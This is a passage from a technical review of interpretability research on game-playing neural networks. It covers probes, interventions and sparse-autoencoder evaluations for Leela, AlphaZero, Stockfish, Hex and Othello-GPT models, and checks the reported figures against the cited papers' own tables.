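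Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, a simpler solved game, using exact best moves as the reference. One model chose a best move in 73% of positions described in words, but in only 44% when the board was drawn with text characters. Its activations were organised mainly by whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Forks (two threats at once) and the symmetries of the board showed up only weakly. However, Nagar and Tan measured which concepts dominate the activations, so the model may still encode forks less prominently.

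The materials for a similar study of Connect Four exist. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) provides a complete solution in a form that works like a lookup table, and Allis's program VICTOR can list the squares that Black can claim. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several networks by self-play and select positions in which their moves preserve the result.
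2. Build pairs of positions that differ by one disc, so that Black can rely on Claimeven for a certain square in one but not in the other.
3. Train probes to tell the two apart at each layer. As a control, repeat this on boards whose cells have been scrambled in a fixed way, as *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did for Hex.
4. Copy the activations for that square from one position to the other. If the network uses Claimeven, it should stop treating White's lines through the square as blocked, and its value and move should change accordingly.

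The pairs would have to distinguish Claimeven from the cruder idea that even rows tend to favour Black, which often gives the same answer. A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because several combinations of Allis's rules can prove the same draw, and the network may use a different one from VICTOR. Garrido Merchán's network for the small Connect Four board would be a useful test of the method, since its rules are known. For checkers, a researcher would first have to extract concepts from the databases, which contain only results.

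### Does Leela look ahead?

In chess, a move often wins because of the moves that follow it. A sacrifice, for example, may allow mate on the next move. An endgame table stores the results of a search but does not search. A network could match the table by recognising won positions, by working out the continuation internally, or by doing some of both, and we cannot determine which by counting its mistakes.

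*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when it runs without external search. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test this one square at a time.

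They altered each puzzle slightly, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the activations of the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential unrelated square was equivalent to cutting it from 50% to only about 37%.

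They also found an attention head that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to that of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect at least as large as cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%. A probe that was given the first move's landing square could predict the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

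The 92% applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The interventions show that Leela uses information about the follow-up, but they don't show how it computes that information. It might go through the moves in order, or recognise a familiar mating pattern that includes the rook's square.

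Later work extended the finding and showed its limits. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves (counting both players' moves), with the seventh close to its limit. Leela also considered alternatives, since disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose another. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split Leela's computation into sparse, readable parts and likewise report that it considers moves in parallel.

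Leela can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead remained, and probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles but failed some others that it had previously solved. The search that generates Leela's training targets strongly favoured the correct moves, so the training objective did not cause these errors. A comparison with an exact solution would count these moves simply as mistakes, even though the network had computed the winning line.

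Looking seven moves ahead cannot explain Leela's results in long endings, where mate may be much further away. The network must also recognise which positions are won, or at least which moves are safe. Haque and colleagues tested an older network than the look-ahead studies did, and the look-ahead studies all used puzzles. Repeating those studies' interventions on endgame-table positions, where the exact distance to mate is known, could show how far Leela calculates and where it starts to rely on recognition.

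## Do chess and Hex networks represent the terms that human experts programmed?

Endgame tables cover only positions with few pieces. For other chess positions, the most detailed reference is a hand-written evaluation function. Shannon's illustrative formula had only a few terms. The function in Stockfish, a free chess engine that leads most rating lists, grew much longer before a neural network took over evaluation in 2020. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on learned evaluation, calls Stockfish's hand-written function "quite a complicated function with a lot of hand-coded knowledge".

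### How a formula supplies labels

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, list the 13 terms of Stockfish's formula. The score of a position *s* is simply their sum:

f(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s).

*Material* adds up the values of the pieces, adjusted for where they stand. *Mobility* counts the safe squares each piece can move to. *King safety* combines weak squares near the king, the pawns sheltering it and the enemy pieces that could attack it. Other terms cover threats, control of the centre, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting. Stockfish calculates most terms for each side and subtracts one side's value from the other's. It also calculates separate values for the middle game and the endgame, then blends them according to how many pieces remain.

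Probes need thousands of labelled positions. People normally have to supply the labels, but here a program can calculate every term for any position. The terms also range from simple counts to judgements that take a player years to learn.

A probe can read a term that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe can read the number of queens on the board from the network's input, before the network has computed anything. A term can also be readable because it correlates with something else. A side that is far ahead in material usually has more mobility too, so a probe could partly predict mobility from a network that tracked only material.

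### Stockfish's terms inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned through self-play, so it could not have copied human concepts from its training data. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network represented them anyway. They looked for the terms of Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They took positions from 100,000 human games, training most probes on 100,000 positions and testing them on 30,000 others.

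The network has 20 layers with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations each. For every concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. For binary concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops, they passed the result through a function that turns it into a probability. Training minimised the average squared error plus a penalty, λ, times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer and has less room to work out the concept by itself.

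They scored the probes for numerical terms by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value in a test position, g the probe's prediction and c̄ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose that three positions have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The probe gets the order right but makes the differences half as large as they should be.

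One control trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, to measure how much the network's own computation adds. The other replaced the concept with random numbers. This second control is weak, because a new position contains no information about its random number, so any probe should fail. Comparing a probe's scores over the course of training is more informative, because the positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so any rise in the score must come from changes in the network.

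Many scores rose during training, often starting at around 32,000 of the million steps. For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low early in training. From 64,000 steps onwards it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, and did so more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead. A second training run gave very similar results. AlphaZero is not publicly available, but Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, obtained similar results with open-source chess networks.

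### Where the AlphaZero probes failed

Probe scores for some concepts stayed close to zero at every layer, and a disproportionate number of these concepts concerned pawns. The network may not represent them, or the penalty on the probe's weights may have kept the probe from detecting them. Suppose 64 activations, one per square, indicate that the opponent's queen can be captured there. A probe limited to a few weights will cover the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest, even though the activations contain all the information. This may affect pawn concepts more because there are more pawns than any other type of piece.

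Scores for threats and for *imbalance* (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues think that the network uses these terms as intermediate results and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If so, the final layer is a poor place to look for the terms that contributed to a decision. But the scores could also drop if later layers never used the terms.

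McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search keeps calculating until an exchange of pieces is over, so its formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network needs to take the capture into account. The mismatch thus came from how Stockfish divides the work between its formula and its search, and a grader who treated the formula as the truth would have marked the network down for accounting for the capture.

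McGrath and colleagues caution that a high score establishes little, because probing measures correlation and not causation, no particular value of r² marks the point where a concept is present, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. A term like *threats* is also partly a matter of opinion, so if a probe for it does badly, the network may have failed to detect the threats or may weigh them differently from Stockfish.

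An intervention could settle some of this, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If an attacked queen is also shielding its own king, moving it to safety would put the king in check, so the move changes both "the queen can be captured" and "the king is in check". Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may create a combination of activations that the network never produces, and the network's response would then mean little.

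### From the terms to the output

McGrath and colleagues also approached the question from the other end by predicting AlphaZero's value output from the terms themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b).

Here c lists the terms for a position, and tanh maps the sum to the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the network's output. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader set of terms, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility mattered from 32,000.

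Before seeing any of these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in judging king safety.

This makes it more plausible that the terms matter to AlphaZero's decisions, but the regression only relates a property of the board to the network's output. The network could reach the same output through a different quantity that correlates with king safety. The probes relate the terms to the network's activations, but neither method tests whether those activations affect the output.

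### Stockfish's network against Stockfish's formula

Stockfish 14.1 contained both the old formula and the network that had replaced it, so Pálsson and Björnsson could run both on the same 100,000 positions. This comparison is less independent than the one with AlphaZero because, according to *Chess AI* (2021), the developers trained Stockfish's first network to predict what the formula would give after a moderately deep search. Some of the agreement between the network and the formula may therefore come from that training.

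They fitted the network's output as a weighted sum of the formula's terms, then used Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to divide the explained variation among the terms. The table gives the shares of the larger terms, plus threats and space.

| Term | Share in the network's output | Share in the formula's output |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (an adjustment for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
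| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Pálsson and Björnsson write that the terms explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's output, which is hard to reconcile with their table. Shapley values must add up to the total r². Over all 13 terms, the formula's column adds up to 1.000, as it should, but the network's adds up to 0.749, so the terms would explain about 75%. With either figure, the network's evaluation differs substantially from the formula's.

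King safety differs most, with a share in the network less than a quarter of its share in the formula. The network still seems to assess king safety, but in a different and apparently better way. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically.

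They also probed the network's input and its first hidden layer. Every term was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input, which suggests that the network had learned to compute something related to them. The score for *winnable*, the second most important term, more than quadrupled, while the score for *space*, one of the least important, hardly improved. These two examples fit the idea that probes reveal which terms matter, but they don't establish it.

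### Testing the probes themselves

Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), checked whether they do. They chose six concepts and trained a separate Stockfish network for each, leaving out every training position in which the concept was true. For example, one network never saw a position in which only one player had both bishops. Each network played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the positions. They measured each concept's importance by the resulting loss in Elo, the standard chess rating scale.

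| Concept removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the last concept to be irrelevant, and its loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The other results fit what chess books teach, in particular that a pair of bishops is worth more than a pair of knights.

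The correlation between a concept's importance and how accurately a probe could read it from the normal network was 0.69 for linear probes, 0.68 for decision trees and 0.73 for small neural networks. Pálsson and Björnsson call these values moderate, but with six concepts, correlations of this size are not statistically significant. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly the same probing accuracy, although losing the bishop pair caused a drop of twice as many points.

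For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on a restricted network, which had never seen the concept in training, as on the normal one. The restricted network can hardly have learned what an extra pair of knights is worth from positions it never saw, but probes could still detect the pair, presumably because the network represents where the pieces are. Accuracy dropped noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair. The size of this drop predicted importance much better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92. Comparing the normal network with an untrained one, a common control that takes much less compute, predicted importance no better than accuracy did.

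A probe can also miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then restore it, which it learned to do almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore contain nearly everything about the position, including whether White has a queen. But linear probes got worse at detecting the queen from these numbers as training went on. A small neural network did better as a probe, though a more powerful probe may compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network.

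The Elo losses are an imperfect standard too. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out positions with one concept also removes whatever else tends to occur in them. The experiment measures how much a network gains by learning from such positions, which is not quite the same as whether the finished network uses the activations that the probe reads.

### Templates in Hex

In Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board. Experts know many *templates*, small patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, as in Allis's Baseinverse rule for Connect Four. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* used nine such patterns to examine an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board. Recognizing a template, unlike judging king safety, doesn't require weighing one advantage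 against another.

The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept. For a stronger control than random numbers, they moved every cell of the board to a fixed new place, ran the network on the scrambled boards, and trained a second probe to detect the same concept. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. *Selectivity* is the accuracy of the probe trained on real boards minus the accuracy of the second probe. If the probes score 95% and 70%, for example, selectivity is 25 points, and only those points are evidence that the network has learned something about Hex.

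Probes detected two concepts involving *ladders* (forced sequences along an edge) very easily, but they also did well on the scrambled control boards, so selectivity was low. The researchers suggest that these patterns are easy to recognise without any knowledge of the game because they have few possible positions.

To test whether the program could use a template, the researchers built 100 boards per concept in which the template decided the game. The opponent attacks the connection, and the program loses unless it replies correctly. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all the templates that help a player connect. It did worse with *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in about 25% of the tests. These concepts were also harder to detect with probes. Training gave the program little incentive to learn them, since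 a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided.

The program started passing the tests before the probes improved, which complicates the apparent agreement between whether the network represents a template and whether the program uses it. At that stage, the program's tree search was finding the right replies, and the network learned the patterns later by imitating the search. A program can therefore act on a template that its network does not yet represent. The researchers also point out that a program could pass all their tests for useful templates by generally blocking an opponent who is about to win. They did not alter the activations to see whether the program would then misplay the template.

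### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined how far a transformer retains human concepts as it computes a move. The model has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search. The concept labels came from people rather than a formula. A standard collection of test positions supplied examples of six strategic ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Expert players also annotated 240 new positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless.

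In the early layers, the best probes recognised the concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy typically fell to 50 to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations as they optimise for winning.

The data don't fully support this explanation of the decline. The last layers have to produce a move, and a concept can drop out of the activations once the network has used it, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for threats. Some concepts also become more readable with depth, as mate threats did in AlphaZero. In Hex, patterns that could win at once were most readable in the final layers, while patterns with only a long-term benefit peaked in the middle. All six concepts in the Chess960 study are long-term, so an early peak would fit the Hex results even if the network did not drift towards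 alien thinking.

Probes trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues put the overall drop at 10 to 20% and take it as evidence that the model relies on memorised patterns, but their table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Some of the drop may come from the probes, which, like the model, were trained only on ordinary positions. When they trained and tested probes on Chess960 alone, accuracy was often lower still. They suggest that these positions are harder for the model to interpret, but a simpler explanation is that about 190 training positions are very few for a probe that can use any of 1,024 activations.

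### Using the terms to change a move

Sandmann and colleagues, whose study of Leela Chess Zero found puzzles that the network solves in an intermediate layer and then gets wrong, used Stockfish's terms without training probes for them. Sandmann and colleagues instead measured which terms each layer's preferred moves would improve. For a position s and a layer ℓ, they calculated

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(s after move m) − c(s)],

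where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer would give to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 30. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5.

Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and late layers increasingly favoured safe ones. To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, the researchers calculated the change in activations that would most reduce the preference for a term, and applied it while the network was running. The most effective change reduced the preference for countering the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

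This result shows that a preference for safe moves, as measured by Stockfish's terms, contributes to the errors, and no probe can give such evidence of what the network uses. It doesn't show that Leela contains those terms, because the researchers chose the change for its effect on the final moves, and any internal quantity that leads to safe play could produce that effect. Sandmann and colleagues therefore call the terms proxies and expect the network to have features that don't match them neatly.

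### One network at different skill levels

Researchers can also connect a concept with behaviour by changing how well the same network plays. The Maia networks predict the move a human player of a given rating would make, so a researcher can change the rating without changing the weights. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that probes' accuracy in reading an overall evaluation of the board depends on the rating setting, while their accuracy on concepts that should not depend on skill stays the same.

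*Playing Dumb* (2026) extends this to 172 rule-based yes-or-no concepts covering control of squares, tactics, king and queen safety, and positional structure. In 93.6% of the positions where Maia-2 blunders at low skill settings but not at high ones, at least one concept marks something that the low-skill prediction fails to deal with and the high-skill prediction handles correctly. With 172 concepts, it is not very surprising that at least one fits. The result shows that the concepts are relevant to the blunders, but not that the network's representation of them causes the difference.

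Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, collected positions where a knight can fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. He removed each of the 128 attention heads in the later Maia-3 in turn and recorded how much the score of the forking move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes. For example, if removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 3 and removing one in layer 6 changes it by 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

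As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network. Other moves, even blunders, also shifted deeper, but by much less. One shallow head contributed about the same at every rating, while deeper heads began contributing at higher ratings. A finding about which layer handles a tactic may therefore hold only for the rating setting used in the measurement. The removed heads affect the move, but the experiment does not establish that they represent the concept of a fork, because it used the definition of a fork only to select test positions.

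### New terms written by language models

Stockfish's programmers included only terms that made the engine stronger, so probes based on those terms miss whatever the programmers left out. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write new terms, each a short program that returns true or false for a position. To explain why one move is better than another, a term should be true in positions that follow the better move and false in those that follow the worse one.

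When asked directly, the models mostly picked up coincidences in the examples, such as a black pawn on a particular square. Press and Golubev found this by testing each term on new positions, including some that followed the better move until a later mistake threw the advantage away. They scored each term by its lowest accuracy on the three types of position, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. They then had it build a collection of terms that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and choose from that. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. Choosing from the collection raised the score to 29.6%, which is still low. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations 59.9% of the time, but 50% is within the margin of error.

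Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well a term separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. But each term is a program that can label any position, so researchers could probe a network for it, as McGrath and colleagues did with Stockfish's terms. Intervening on the activations could then show whether the network's choice of move depends on the term.

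## Can the rules of a board game grade methods that find features without labels?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it returns thousands of features, and nobody knows which ones it should have found. So researchers have relied on indirect measures, such as how few features are active at a time and how well the network still works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. An autoencoder can score well on these even if its features mean nothing to a person, and judging features by eye is slow and inconsistent.

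A short program can replay the moves of a board game and report exactly what is on every square. Researchers can therefore check features against thousands of positions automatically, provided the network keeps track of the board.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next square without being given the rules or a description of the board.

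The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Playing a whole game without an illegal move is harder. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled moves from Othello-GPT's predicted probabilities, and 115 of 1,000 games contained an illegal move.

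Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

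In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of black and white. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

A disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Suppose one activation is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when they are equal. No weighted sum of the two can detect this, but a small neural network can, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes worked. The figure of 75% also makes sense, because about 53% of squares are empty and a linear probe can recognise those. Guessing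 the colour of the other 47% adds 23 or 24 points, for a total of about 76%.

The reference was correct for every square and the network had the information, but the linear test failed because the labels categorized the discs differently from the network. A correct reference can therefore produce a false negative when its categories differ from the network's, and researchers who don't know the network's categories may not notice.

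### Does the network use its board?

Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations, so that a disc appeared to change sides. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. The network therefore uses this representation of the board to choose moves.

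Not every network with a readable board uses it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a four-layer version did but a single-layer version did not. Linear probes could read the board from the single-layer version, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

Even the full network does not always work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that the legal moves were correct at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the network's moves in these positions, so it probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

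### Scoring features against a thousand properties

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used properties of the board as reference answers for evaluating sparse autoencoders. They studied Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. For Othello, they defined 128 yes-or-no properties, two for each square. For chess, they defined 768 about which piece is on which square and 140 about matters such as checks, forks and legal moves. Code can check all of these properties, which total about 1,000.

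They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value. Its *precision* for a property is how often the property holds when the feature is on, and its *recall* is how often the feature is on when the property holds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

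*Coverage* is the F1 score of the best single feature for each property, averaged over all properties. *Board reconstruction* checks whether the features together are enough to rebuild the board. It uses only features with at least 95% precision on a separate set of games, and counts a property as present whenever any of its features is on.

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions. One feature is on in 120 of these, perhaps those that also have a pawn on e4, and another is on in 60 of the rest. Neither is ever on without the knight. The first feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 score is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and this score counts towards coverage. At least one of the two features is on in 180 of the 200 positions, so their joint F1 score is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95, although the full reconstruction score combines all properties in each position. Suppose a third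 feature is on in all 200 positions and in 50 others. Its precision is only 0.8, so it is left out of the reconstruction, but its F1 score of 0.89 raises coverage.

The table gives the best scores for what is on each square.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
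| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders found much of the board without labels, but less than the probes did, so they missed information that the activations contain. Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features represent combinations of pieces, like the two in the example.

The gap in Othello coverage between the published 0.52 and the probes' 0.99 is smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring program divides by 192 properties, three per square, but ignores empty squares, so only 128 properties can score and the maximum is 0.667. If this maximum applies to the published 0.52, that score is equivalent to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes' 0.99 exceeds the maximum, so it must have been calculated differently.

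Scores for individual chess properties need to be compared with both a probe and an untrained network. The table gives the F1 scores for a linear probe and the best single feature.

| Property | Probe, trained network | Feature, trained network | Feature, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
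| En passant (a rare pawn capture) is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The feature for en passant is impressive, since this capture is legal only immediately after a particular pawn move. The score of 0.96 for the queen is weak evidence of learning, because an untrained network reaches 0.93. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the move number is enough for a good guess. For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues ignored pieces on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an autoencoder on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

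The low scores for forks and pins don't necessarily mean the autoencoder failed. The probes also did badly, so the network may not represent these concepts, at least not linearly. The program's labels can't settle this because they only show whether a fork is on the board.

### What later studies found with these scores

Other researchers soon adopted the approach. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies the coverage score to a different kind of network. *Playing Dumb* selects autoencoders for Maia-2 in the same way as Karvonen and colleagues, because a good reconstruction of the activations does not show that the features capture anything about chess.

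Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs on Othello-GPT. They chose versions with similar numbers of active features, between 184 and 260, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from sparsity. Board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Differences in training may explain part of this spread, since five autoencoders came from Karvonen and colleagues and the other three were new and used rescaled activations.

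Cao and colleagues also used the features to detect illegal moves without labels. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next, since the shift tends to be unusually small around an illegal move. With raw activations, an illegal move got a more suspicious score than a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. With the best autoencoder's features, this rose to about 75%. Several autoencoder designs improved on the raw activations, but a linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 94% in a similar test.

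Autoencoders also did worse than probes at editing a network's representation of the board. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) describes edits to how a 12-layer chess network represents the contents of a square. Success was judged by the probability that the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on autoencoder features. The probes were most accurate in later layers, but edits worked best in earlier ones, so a probe's accuracy does not guarantee that edits based on it will work.

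Coverage may also repeat the mistake of the black and white labels in a subtler form. It rewards an autoencoder for having a separate feature for each combination of square and owner, such as "my disc on C3". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes ignore. Cao and colleagues trained a probe that combines one set of directions for squares with another for owners. It was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for separate probes, and had 58% as many parameters. If the network represents the board with shared directions like these, an autoencoder that found them would describe the network well but still get a low coverage score.

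### Neurons that follow rules

Board features describe what the network represents, and the next step is to find out how it computes a legal move from the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe individual neurons by rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square, the last move and the discs that it flipped. Each tree could apply up to four successive tests. The branches that lead to high activation give a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine", which is a pattern that makes a move legal.

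In layer 5 (counting from 0 to 7), 913 of the 2,048 neurons had a tree that explained more than 70% of the variation in their activation. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well. When they removed the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested whether the rules were specific to one pattern. A move can be legal because of a diagonal or a row, for example. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of these patterns and measured the effect on the move when only that pattern made it legal, and when only the other did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, where the method worked best.

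| Effect on the legal move | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

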